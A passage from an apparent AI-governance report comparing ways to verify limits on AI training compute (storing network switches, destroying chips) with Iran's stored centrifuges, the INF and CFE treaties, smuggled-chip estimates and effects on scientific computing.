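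Spare parts also complicate inspection. Karas notes that monitoring a warhead store can't rule out extra warheads hidden elsewhere, so inspectors would still have to check the missiles. Spare network parts could be hidden too, so inspectors at a data centre should watch the empty ports as well as the store. Blair and colleagues proposed electronic seals that report by encrypted satellite link if someone replaces a missing missile part. Similar seals on switch ports could reveal reconnection within minutes, but they would not slow it.

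Keeping the parts outside the owner's control would delay rebuilding further. A state that stored its parts 100 kilometres away on its own territory could collect them within a day or two. If a rival or neutral country held them, the state would have to buy, requisition or make replacements. The owner would want a guarantee of getting the parts back when the agreement ended, and it might refuse to let a rival hold equipment on which its economy relied.

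Unlike a stored warhead, a disconnected cluster also remains economically useful, because it can still do civilian work with models that fit on the chips that remain linked. Eight H100s together have 640 GB of memory, enough for a model with several hundred billion weights at one byte each. A single GB300 chip has 288 GB, even with the NVLink trays removed. This makes the measure easier to accept than shutting down the site, but the halls keep their power, cooling and staff. Like the centrifuges that Iran put into storage after its 2015 nuclear deal, the missing parts would return to a working facility.

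De-alerting also differs in purpose. It protects both governments from their own mistakes, so each has some reason to want its weapons to take longer to prepare. A government planning to break a training cap would want to shorten the delay. It could rehearse the refit at a small site and stockpile tools without touching the stored parts, and these preparations would look like normal maintenance.

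### Would states race to reconnect?

States could also race to rebuild under this measure, because the faster one might finish training a model before the other could start. Suppose two states each have 1.1 million H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 27 days. One makes its own switches and can reconnect its site in 19 days with a large crew. The other has to wait 90 days for parts. The faster state would finish its model on day 46, before its rival's parts arrived. With a tenth of the chips, each run would take nine months, and the 71-day head start would matter less.

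The nuclear argument about retaliation doesn't transfer well, because a country can answer a first strike with its surviving warheads but not with a cluster that is still waiting for switches. However, a newly trained model doesn't automatically destroy the rival's chips, so finishing second may be less disastrous than losing a nuclear exchange. How much less depends on what the model can do, which neither government would know in advance.

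Karas's demand for equal re-arming times therefore applies to AI clusters too. Negotiators would have to compare each side's crews, spare parts and domestic suppliers, and could require the side that refits faster to store more parts or give up more control over them. They would have to repeat the comparison as factories expanded.

The American review treated the re-alerting period as dangerous because it invites attack. For a training cap, the same delay gives other governments time to respond. They could bomb or sabotage the store before the owner emptied it, which might be less escalatory than attacking a data centre. But if a state withdrew some switches for a legitimate repair and its rival mistook this for a breakout, the rival would have a reason to strike quickly. An agreement would need to require advance notice of every withdrawal and limit how many parts could leave at once.

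## Iran's stored centrifuges after the 2015 nuclear deal

There are few examples in the history of de-alerting of a state taking its equipment back out of storage, but Iran did this with its uranium centrifuges. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran put about 13,000 of them into monitored storage, and it began reinstalling them in 2019.

### Cascades and breakout time

A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms of uranium-238 drift towards the wall. This leaves the gas near the centre with slightly more uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a nuclear explosion. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers pipe about 160 or 170 of them together into a cascade, which passes the enriched gas forward and sends the rest back. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235 and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. Nuclear breakout time covers producing the weapons-grade uranium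 but not building the bomb.

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The time needed follows the same pattern as the length of a training run:

enrichment time = W / (n × s)

Here W is the work required, n the number of centrifuges and s the work each one does in a year. The work depends on the starting material:

W = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

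P, T and F are the kilograms of product, waste and starting material, and p, t and f are the fractions of each that are uranium-235. Inspectors usually count 25 kg of uranium-235 as one bomb's worth, which is the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%.

| Starting material | Work for one bomb's worth | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | About 5,400 SWU | None |
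| Reactor fuel (3.67%) | About 1,500 SWU | Nearly three-quarters |
| Highly enriched uranium (60%) | About 60 SWU | 99% |

The figures assume waste containing 0.3%, 0.7% and 20% uranium-235 respectively. A stock of enriched uranium therefore represents enrichment work already done, and it can shorten a breakout far more than extra centrifuges can.

### What went into storage

The deal, reprinted in full in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, limited Iran for ten years to running 5,060 IR-1s, its first-generation centrifuges, at its main plant in Natanz. Another 1,044 IR-1s could stay at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, but Iran could not put uranium in them for 15 years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*, Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges installed before it cut the number to these 6,104.

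| Centrifuges | Number | What Iran did with them |
|---|---|---|
| IR-1s at the main Natanz plant | 5,060 | Could keep enriching, up to 3.67% |
| IR-1s at Fordow | 1,044 | Left them installed, without uranium |
| Other IR-1s at the main Natanz plant | About 10,000 | Stored them |
| More advanced IR-2ms at the main Natanz plant | About 1,000 | Stored them |
| IR-2ms and IR-4s at the Natanz pilot plant | 164 of each | Stored them |
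| Other machines, mostly from Fordow | Under 2,000 | Stored them |

Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* gives the third and fourth figures, and the last is the remainder of the 13,000. Iran stored the machines in Hall B, an underground hall in the main Natanz plant. It also had to store the pipes, valves and electrical converters that had joined the machines into cascades. The deal did not require Iran to dismantle the stored machines.

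Iran dismantled its centrifuges quickly, removing 4,112 IR-1s from the neighbouring hall in about four weeks, or 147 a day (World Nuclear News, *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants*). On 16 January 2016 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, confirmed that the required machines were in Hall B (IAEA, *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2016). Removing Fordow's remaining equipment took another year (Amano, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran*, 2017).

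Inspectors were to monitor the stored centrifuges continuously for 15 years, using measures such as electronic seals, and could visit the plant daily on request. Iran could remove an IR-1 from storage only to replace a failed one, after inspectors had confirmed the failure. It could make new IR-1s only if the stock of spares fell to 500.

The agreement also covered the manufacture of new machines. For 20 years, Iran had to give inspectors an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, the hardest centrifuge parts to make, and let them monitor the equipment that produces these parts. Without this, Iran could have left the stored centrifuges untouched and built a second set elsewhere.

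### Where the extra time came from

The US government estimated that Iran's breakout time was two to three months before the deal and at least a year after it. A rough calculation can separate the causes of this increase. It assumes that each IR-1 does 0.9 SWU a year and that about 10,000 machines were enriching before the deal, since roughly half of those installed were idle. At that rate, 5,060 machines do about 4,550 SWU a year, which fits the Bipartisan Policy Center's estimate that they could produce 1,400 to 2,000 kg of reactor-grade material a year.

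The deal also cut Iran's stock of enriched uranium from 10,000 kg to 300 kg, according to Senator Manchin's office. Iran sold the excess abroad or diluted it. The remaining 300 kg of gas contained about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of what a bomb needs. Iran would have had to enrich the rest for a bomb from natural uranium.

| Centrifuges running | Large stock at 3.67% | Stock of 300 kg |
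|---|---|---|
| 10,000 IR-1s | 2 months | 6 months |
| 5,060 IR-1s | 4 months | 12 months |

Halving the number of machines doubles the time, and cutting the stock roughly triples it. The results closely match the American estimates, though the calculation ignores the time needed to rearrange cascades.

The one-year breakout time also depended on keeping the IR-2ms out of use. If each does about 4 SWU a year, adding the stored ones to the 5,060 IR-1s could double Iran's enrichment capacity. If Iran had started a breakout in 2016 and needed two months to reinstall the IR-2ms, the breakout time would have fallen to about seven months.

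Limits on research kept the estimate from falling as Iran's designs improved. For ten years, Iran could test the advanced IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8 models only in small numbers. After the eighth year, it could make up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s annually, but without rotors until the tenth.

### Taking the machines out again

The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then broke them in steps about 60 days apart. It exceeded the 300 kg stockpile limit on 1 July 2019 and the 3.67% enrichment limit a week later. In September it dropped the limits on centrifuge research, in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, and in January 2020 it announced that it would no longer respect the limit on the number of centrifuges.

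| Announced | Machines | Condition beforehand | Enriching by | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2019 | First of the IR-1s left at Fordow | Installed, without uranium | 9 November 2019 | 4 days |
| September 2019 | 164 IR-2ms and 164 IR-4s, Natanz pilot plant | Stored | Early 2020 | Up to 6 months |
| 2 December 2020 | Three cascades of 174 IR-2ms, main Natanz plant | Probably stored | February to about 1 April 2021 | 2 to 4 months |
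| February 2021 | 166 IR-6s at Fordow | Probably new | 1 December 2021 | 10 months |

Iran was not always hurrying, so these times reflect politics as well as engineering. The third case is probably the closest to a real rush, because Iran's parliament had just passed a law requiring the government to install 1,000 IR-2ms within three months. Iran still needed about four months to bring 522 of them into use, roughly four a day. It had removed IR-1s more than 30 times as fast. Reinstalling a cascade requires new connections, leak tests and a gradual start, none of which is needed to dismantle one.

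The four days at Fordow show that leaving a cascade idle but complete provides little protection. The machines were in place, and Iran needed only to bring in uranium gas and feed it to them. An AI cluster that an agreement has merely switched off would be in the same condition.

Iran kept most of the IR-1s in storage. It added only six IR-1 cascades, a little over 1,000 machines, to the 30 already at Natanz, and concentrated on more advanced models. By 2025 it had installed several thousand advanced centrifuges. The store had held only about 1,300 of these, so Iran must have built most of the others after the deal began to collapse.

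Iran also ended the monitoring of its workshops in February 2021. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges in the declared plants but could no longer tell how many Iran was making.

### Why the estimates fell

American officials published several breakout estimates over these years, each for the first bomb's worth of uranium.

| Date | Official source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | Obama administration | 2 to 3 months |
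| 2016 | Obama administration | At least a year |
| January 2021 | Antony Blinken, nominee for Secretary of State | 3 to 4 months |
| February 2023 | Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official | About 12 days |
| July 2024 | Blinken, as Secretary of State | 1 to 2 weeks |
| May 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Probably less than a week |

In January 2021 few of the stored centrifuges were back in use, but Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium was more than ten times the deal's limit. The calculation above gives a breakout time of four months for 5,060 IR-1s and a large stock, so the stock alone could explain almost the whole fall from a year.

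The same method gives a rough idea of what caused the later falls. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest as it was in 2016.

| Change from 2016 | Calculated breakout time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| The stored IR-2ms return to service | 6 months |
| Total enrichment capacity grows tenfold, mostly through new machines | 5 weeks |
| Iran has the 60% uranium it owned in June 2025 | 5 days |

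The tenfold figure only loosely approximates Iran's capacity in 2025, and preparing the cascades would add days to the last result. The causes also overlap, because Iran needed centrifuges, including some from storage, to make the 60% uranium. But once it had that uranium, even the 5,060 old machines it was always allowed to run could have finished the enrichment within about a week.

Iran broke the deal's limits in small, public steps over six years, and inspectors reported most of them within days. Each step shortened Iran's breakout time, which is the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, but Iran never rushed to produce that uranium.

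### Parts that Iran disabled

The deal imposed stricter measures on a few items than on the centrifuges. Iran was building a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium, the other material used in bombs. Iran had to remove the reactor's calandria, the vessel that holds the fuel channels, and fill its openings with concrete. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes this as destroying the core, although the IAEA (2016) confirmed that Iran kept the disabled vessel.

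Iran also disabled one of the cascades at the Natanz pilot plant by removing the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes.

Filling the reactor vessel with concrete was harder to reverse than storing centrifuges, but it did not rule out a replacement. In January 2019 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said on television that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes for the vessel. Iran apparently did not use them to restore the original design. The reactor was still under construction in June 2025, more than nine years after the concrete was poured, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Part of the delay was intended, because the deal committed other countries to helping Iran rebuild the reactor in a form that would produce little plutonium, which gave Iran less reason to go back to the old one.

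Removing enriched uranium also had a limited effect, because Iran kept the means to make more. It got rid of 98% of its stock, but by 13 June 2025 it had 9,875 kg, by the IAEA's estimate, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Those 440.9 kg would be enough for about nine bombs if enriched further.

### The strikes and the loss of access

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. According to *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The two governments argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon, but the inspectors said they had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

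By the end of June the IAEA had decided to withdraw its inspectors for safety reasons, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. An agreement to resume inspections, signed in Cairo in September, lasted ten weeks. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In June 2026 the US and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that would have let Iran dilute its enriched uranium on site under inspection, but three weeks later President Trump declared it over, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

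By November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites. They also didn't know the location of a fourth enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the first strikes, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* (2026) reported that Iran's deputy foreign minister said access would have to wait until the war ended permanently.

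Nobody outside Iran can say what remains of the centrifuge store. The IAEA reported in June 2026 that it could give no information on Iran's current centrifuge inventory because it had lost access to the workshops in 2021. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran moved enriched uranium centrifuges to Natanz, Israeli, US officials assess* describes an Israeli assessment that Iran had moved centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. Inspectors have not been able to check it.

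The strikes may have set Iran's enrichment back much further than storing its centrifuges did, but they also ended the inspections that other governments had relied on to know what Iran owned. A government that bombed a supervised data centre could likewise lose track of any chips the owner had moved beforehand.

### Lessons for stored chips

Iran's experience is a reason to store many kinds of parts. Reinstalling the IR-2m centrifuges took months, partly because the cascades also needed pipes and testing. An AI agreement could similarly remove switches, cables and transceivers together, but a large crew could refit them all within a week, because they are easier to connect than a cascade, which has to hold a vacuum.

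Most of the stored centrifuges stayed in the plant where they had been installed, and none left the country. Storing them in Hall B made inspection easy, since the inspectors were already visiting the plant, but it also let Iran reach the centrifuges immediately once it decided to ignore the inspectors. Storing chips or switches in a neighbouring hall would have the same drawback.

Inspectors would also have to monitor factories. Most of Iran's added capacity came from centrifuges that did not exist in 2015, and a state that can make its own accelerators or network switches could likewise expand with new equipment. Stored equipment would matter much more in a state that depends on imports, because that state could not make replacements. The owner may eventually lose interest in the oldest chips, as Iran did with its stored IR-1s.

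The deal's procedures for handling violations were designed for a breakout that would take many months. A complaint could go through a joint commission for 15 days, foreign ministers for 15 and the commission again for 5. If the Security Council then failed to act within 30 days, the old UN sanctions returned, for a total of 65 days, well within a year. A state that seized a cluster the size of Colossus 2 could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 27 days, before the first 35 days of review had ended.

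Iran and the inspectors had 14 days to settle a request for access to a suspicious site, the commission then had 7 days to advise, and Iran had 3 days to comply. A hidden site with 5,000 H100s could complete four training runs of 10^24 FLOP in those 24 days.

### Where the comparison fails

The largest part of the time the deal added came from removing enriched uranium, and AI has no good equivalent of that step. Like enriched uranium, a trained model stores work already done, but its owner can copy it onto a few disks. Training a new model with 10^27 FLOP would take almost ten months on 100,000 H100s. If a state kept an existing frontier model and could improve it to a forbidden level with a tenth of that computation, it would need only 29 days. Inspectors could ship uranium abroad and weigh what was left, but they could never be sure that a state had deleted every copy of a model.

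After a nuclear breakout, the state must also turn the fissile material into a weapon. This could take months or longer, which gives other governments time to respond. A finished model needs no comparable step, although the state may need time to test it and put it to use.

Iran lost little economically by storing its centrifuges, because its only nuclear power station ran on imported Russian fuel. AI chips do useful work every day, so their owners would press for exemptions that Iran never needed. Centrifuges break down often, and Iran used some of the stored machines to replace failed ones. Stored chips would probably last well, but they would lose much of their commercial value within a few years.

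Finally, Iran was a weaker state facing powers that could impose sanctions and bomb its plants. If the United States or China took its chips out of storage, the other would face a rival able to retaliate, so it might tolerate small violations for longer than Western governments tolerated Iran's.

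## Destroying surplus chips

A state that breaks an agreement can retrieve stored equipment, as Iran did with some of its centrifuges, but it has to make or buy replacements for shredded chips. Inspectors can also easily see that a chip is in pieces, whereas checking that a working chip does only permitted work takes special equipment and constant access.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, bases a proposal on this difference. He suggests that the United States and China each destroy a share of their chips once AI reaches an agreed level of capability. He argues that this deal would be easy to enforce, in reply to people who say the two countries could never verify a deal to slow AI. He concedes that a well-run broader agreement would probably be better, because the chips could then still be used for safety research or ordinary economic work.

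Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has made a related proposal, *Cull the GPUs*. (The H100 is a GPU, or graphics processing unit.) His group's Plan A, by contrast, would have rivals destroy chips only if the deal broke down.

Krueger (2026), in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, goes furthest, calling on governments to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would compensate the companies and pay people who hand in unaccounted chips, perhaps well above the market price. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little besides AI, since phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years. He warns that the measure works less well the longer governments wait, because chips spread and openly available models improve.

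### What a cut does to the training run

Training time is inversely proportional to the number of chips, so destroying 90% of them makes a run ten times as long. The 10^27 FLOP run that would take 27 days at a seized Colossus 2 would then take almost nine months, even if the inspectors had left.

A low cap on training compute is much harder to protect by destroying chips. The remaining 110,000 H100-equivalents would pass the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty in about six hours. To make that run take 60 days, the state would have to destroy more than 99.9% of the site's chips. Any cut that governments are likely to accept would help mainly against frontier-scale runs.

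### Chips that nobody counted

If two governments agree to keep 10% of their chips, and one of them owns a further 5% that nobody counted, it ends up with 15%, half as much again as intended. In general:

actual stock ÷ intended stock = (k + h) ÷ k = 1 + h/k

Here k is the share of counted chips that the parties keep, and h is the number of uncounted chips as a share of the counted ones. Because k is in the denominator, the same counting error matters more when the parties keep a smaller share.

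| Agreed cut | Intended remainder | Remainder if 5% went uncounted | Actual ÷ intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |
| 75% | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| 95% | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| 99% | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The 99% cut would deliver the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart ask for. If 5% of the chips went uncounted, the slowdown would be only about seventeenfold.

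Overestimating a state's stockpile also causes problems. If a state owns 100,000 chips but its rival believes it owns 105,000, a 90% cut obliges it to destroy 94,500. It keeps 5,500, about half of the 10,000 the agreement meant to allow. Under a 96% cut, it would have to destroy 100,800 chips, more than it has, so its honest declaration would look like cheating.

Greenblatt thinks intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other side's chip stock to within 5%, partly because he expects little concealment until late, so ordinary business records will exist. A reader of his proposal doubted this because public estimates of chip production vary so much. SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's figures for the 2025 output of Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, differ by 50%. US officials estimated that the company could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. China's total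 stock also includes imports and chips from earlier years, so a 50% error in Huawei's annual output would cause a smaller percentage error in the total, but that error could easily exceed 5%.

Smuggling adds much more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, about a third of the country's computing power. Part of the evidence comes from criminal cases, such as one in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China through an intermediary. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported.

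Negotiators would also have to decide which country's quota each chip counts toward. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts both the chips inside China and those abroad that Chinese users can access. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia could count toward China's quota, Malaysia's or neither.

### Why hidden chips matter more after a deep cut

When the parties destroy their declared chips, any hidden chips make up a larger share of those that remain. Existing estimates give a rough idea of this effect for the United States and China.

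Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. About 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, or about 10.8 million of the 15 million. Epoch AI's estimate for China, given in a press article quoted in the chip industry newsletter *Weekly*, is 1.16 million at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. The table adds the median of 660,000 smuggled chips and assumes that inspectors find none of them.

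| Cut in counted chips | United States | China, counted and smuggled | US stock ÷ Chinese stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 million | 1.8 million | 5.9 |
| 50% | 5.4 million | 1.2 million | 4.4 |
| 90% | 1.1 million | 780,000 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 108,000 | 670,000 | 0.16 |

A 90% cut would nearly eliminate the American lead, and a 99% cut would put China six times ahead. These outcomes are close to a worst case for the United States, because a real search would find many of the smuggled chips. American negotiators would still have good reason to demand an account of those chips before the United States destroys its own.

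Plan A's assurance that a secret project could not overtake the open ones depends on the size of the open projects. In the *AI 2040* scenario, hidden chips make up 1/400 of the world's stock. If governments had destroyed 99% of the legal chips, there would be one hidden chip for every four legal ones left.

One of the scenario's authors raised this objection in an online discussion about dismantling the supply chain. They imagined that in 2040 governments are still arguing about how to restart AI research safely, while a secret project with 100,000 chips has made its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient. The project is a few years from fully automating AI research and would probably reach superintelligence within a few more.

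A defender of dismantling replied that two governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip factories would be unlikely to start such a project. The defender put the chance of spies discovering one at over 70%, and expected the other side to bomb it. The hidden chips would also wear out after about five years and could not be replaced. Another participant answered that fear of AI would only lead governments to set a lower cap, and that each would still gain by secretly exceeding it.

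The wear-out argument holds for a project that lasts a decade, but not for a ten-month run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s. Governments have to weigh this risk against Forethought's fear that a large legal stock would let countries resume their race very quickly if an agreement collapsed. Destroying chips reduces the danger of a rapid race but makes the remaining hidden chips more valuable.

### How quickly factories undo a cut

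If production continues, new chips soon replace the destroyed ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026.

It would be a mistake to assume that the surviving tenth of the stock has to regrow at 2.6-fold a year, which would take 29 months. Destroying chips leaves the factories running at the same rate as before. If the stock would have multiplied by g each year, the factories add g^t − 1 times the original stock in t years. They make up for a cut of c when this equals c, so:

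replacement time = ln(1 + c) ÷ ln(g)

| Cut | Production keeps growing | Production stays at its current rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 8 months | 11 months |

Other growth figures change the first column by about a month at most. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed accelerators equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than an eighth of the world's stock in January.

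The effect of even a 90% cut therefore shrinks quickly. The world's stock would be about five months behind the old trend after one year and less than two months behind after two.

The effect would differ between countries. Chinese companies' stock grew from about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, or about 460,000 a year. At that pace they would need 27 months to replace 90% of their counted stock, and longer if they lost access to foreign chips. China would probably refuse equal percentage cuts without limits on production, and the United States would probably refuse them without an account of smuggled chips.

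Limits on production look easier to enforce than limits on use, because very few companies can make the parts. According to If Anyone Builds It, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. TSMC probably makes the type used in AI chips in only two or three plants. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. The notes suggest monitoring memory production, processor fabrication and every later step, including packaging and server assembly.

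The draft treaty would let chip production continue under monitoring because the chips are so useful. The notes describe a ban on all new AI chips as an alternative if monitoring or efforts to prevent smuggling failed. Krueger's plan would also include machines and factories. The notes treat these more strictly than chips because a factory can add to a country's capacity for many years. Without stricter rules on factories, a state could join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave.

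A reader of Krueger's essay asked whether he wanted to shut TSMC, which also makes phone processors. Inspectors can tell AI chips from phone processors by the AI chips' large memory and specialised matrix circuits, so a factory could keep making phone processors. But a state that broke the agreement could switch the same machines back to AI chips. An advanced processor takes roughly three months to pass through the factory, and packaging takes more time, so the first new chips might appear four or five months after the decision. That is comparable to the 122 days xAI took to build its Memphis data centre. Destroying the machines would delay the state far longer, but it would also end the factory's production of phone processors.

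Slowing chip production would greatly delay rebuilding even without a complete ban. At a tenth of the current rate, factories would need more than five years to replace half the stock. If chips last about five years, by then old ones would be failing as fast as new ones arrived, and the stock would never return to its former size.

### How two treaties destroyed weapons

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) show how rivals can watch each other destroy equipment.

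The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. A protocol allowed crews to burn or blow up the missiles and each side to launch up to 100 of them during the first six months. The Soviet Union launched 72 of its SS-20s. Each side's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles and, for 13 years, visited its former bases at short notice, 20 times a year at first and 10 by the end.

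The CFE Treaty, which 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, capped each bloc's tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in Europe. In 40 months, the parties destroyed or converted more than 50,000 of these weapons. Under the treaty's rules, crews cutting up a tank had to sever the gun barrel within ten centimetres of the breech, among other cuts, while crews using a wrecking ball had to keep dropping it until the hull had cracked in at least three places. Governments announced where they would do the work and could not refuse inspectors, who recorded serial numbers and could mark the equipment beforehand.

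Both treaties left some equipment uncounted. Before signing the CFE Treaty, the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. In 1990 it emerged that the Soviet Union had transferred SS-23 missiles, which the INF Treaty banned, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. A state could likewise move accelerators to a friendly country before joining a chip agreement.

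The CFE Treaty let armies replace tanks as long as they stayed below its ceilings. The INF Treaty banned production, and American inspectors monitored the gates of the Votkinsk missile factory for 13 years because it had assembled SS-20s and was now building a permitted missile. An agreement to destroy chips without a lasting ceiling would be weaker than either treaty.

### Witnessing the destruction of a chip

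No public protocol for destroying AI chips under inspection seems to exist, but the two treaties suggest what one would need.

Inspectors would first have to confirm that the items were working accelerators, since owners would have an incentive to hand over broken ones. They could check serial numbers against sales records and run a test calculation on a random sample. If 5% of a delivery were dead or fake, testing 59 chips would find at least one of them with 95% probability. If only 1% were, inspectors would need to test about 300 chips for the same probability.

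The method of destruction would have to ruin the high-bandwidth memory as well as the processor. Industrial hard-disk shredders could probably do this. Most of the labour would be removing the chips from their servers. At ten minutes a chip, 130 people working ten hours a day could remove 100,000 H100s in about 13 days.

The parties would also have to count computing power instead of chips. An owner with 500,000 H100s and 500,000 newer chips, each with the computing power of two and a half H100s, could scrap all the H100s and claim a 50% cut, but its computing power would fall by only 29%. Measuring computing power in H100-equivalents would still leave out memory, so an owner would prefer to keep the chips with the most memory.

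The INF Treaty also let each side remove the nuclear device and the guidance system from a missile before destroying the rest, and the United States reused some of the warheads in bombs. A data centre would similarly keep its building, power, cooling and network after its chips were destroyed. An experienced crew needs three to five weeks to install 100,000 new chips in such a building. If the agreement left these buildings standing, inspectors would have to watch deliveries to them.

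### Chips that still have work to do

Critics of Greenblatt's proposal have objected that surplus warheads contribute nothing to the economy unless someone turns their uranium into reactor fuel, as Russia did for American power stations between 1993 and 2013. But even an old accelerator can do useful civilian work. Demand for chips currently exceeds supply. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on the expansion of AI computing and warns that rising prices could shut out researchers and scientists. The CFE Treaty let governments convert a limited number of tanks into civilian vehicles such as bulldozers and fire engines. A similar rule for chips would bring back the problem of verifying their use, which destruction is supposed to avoid.

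The usual reply is that old chips lose value quickly. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 in the last quarter of 2025 bought about 2.3 times as much computing performance as a dollar spent on an H100 or H200. Older chips also use more electricity for the same work.

However, chips stay useful for training longer than this suggests. According to IFP, an American think tank, previous generations have stayed in use for frontier training for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on chips from the H100's generation, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Any chips powerful enough to be worth destroying would therefore still be valuable to their owners.

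Destroying only old chips would also not achieve a deep cut, because they provide too little of the world's computing power. If the stock had always grown 2.6-fold a year, chips more than four years old would provide only about 2% of the total, and those more than two years old about 15%. The real shares are probably smaller, because the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Even at 2.6-fold growth, owners who destroyed their oldest chips first would have to destroy nearly everything more than nine months old to halve the stock. For a 90% cut, they could keep only what they had bought in the previous six weeks.

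## Costs to scientific computing and large-model inference

A limit on links or cluster size lets every chip stay in use, but it hinders work that needs many chips to operate closely together, such as simulating weather, fluids and molecules or running the largest AI models. The July 2026 traffic test covered only AI workloads, and MIRI lists weather simulation among the uses it did not examine.

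### Why simulations exchange data at every step

A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates each cell's next state from its own state and its neighbours'. Each chip handles one patch of the grid, so before every step it needs the latest values from the cells just outside its patch, which other chips hold. Copies of an AI model can train separately for a while and then average their weights, but a weather model can't delay its exchanges this way, because outdated edge values cause errors that spread inward with each step.

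*SD3* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a global weather model with cells 1.5 kilometres wide. On 24,576 GPUs, it simulates 206 days of weather per day. Its shortest time step covers 2.25 seconds of weather and takes about 11 milliseconds to run. Each GPU holds a patch of 96 by 96 columns of air. If it needs a border three cells deep, it has to receive an eighth as many columns as it holds, perhaps once per step.

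With 3,072 GPUs, the patches are larger and the border is only about 4% of each. This helps explain why eight times as many GPUs made the model run only 3.1 times as fast. Liang and colleagues mainly blame the growing share of time spent on communication.

Some calculations also need a sum over the whole machine. The ocean part of ICON, a German-led climate model, solves one set of equations that links every point on the sea surface. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) states that global communication dominates this solver, with very little computing in between. Sea-ice calculations also communicate often. *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (2026) reports a test of an ocean model on four GPUs in which each step included 120 rounds of sea-ice calculation, each with its own data exchange. The rounds took about 14 milliseconds in total, or roughly a tenth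 of a millisecond each.

Lattice physics calculates how quarks and gluons behave on a four-dimensional grid of space and time with 10 million to a billion points. Each chip handles a patch of the grid. A four-dimensional patch has more neighbours than a three-dimensional one, so a larger share of its points lie on the border. *Future Requirements of Lattice Field Theory Calculations on European High-Performance Computing Facilities* (Aarts, Bali and colleagues, 2026) identifies fast links with short delays as a key requirement, because the calculation combines exchanges between neighbours with frequent sums over all chips.

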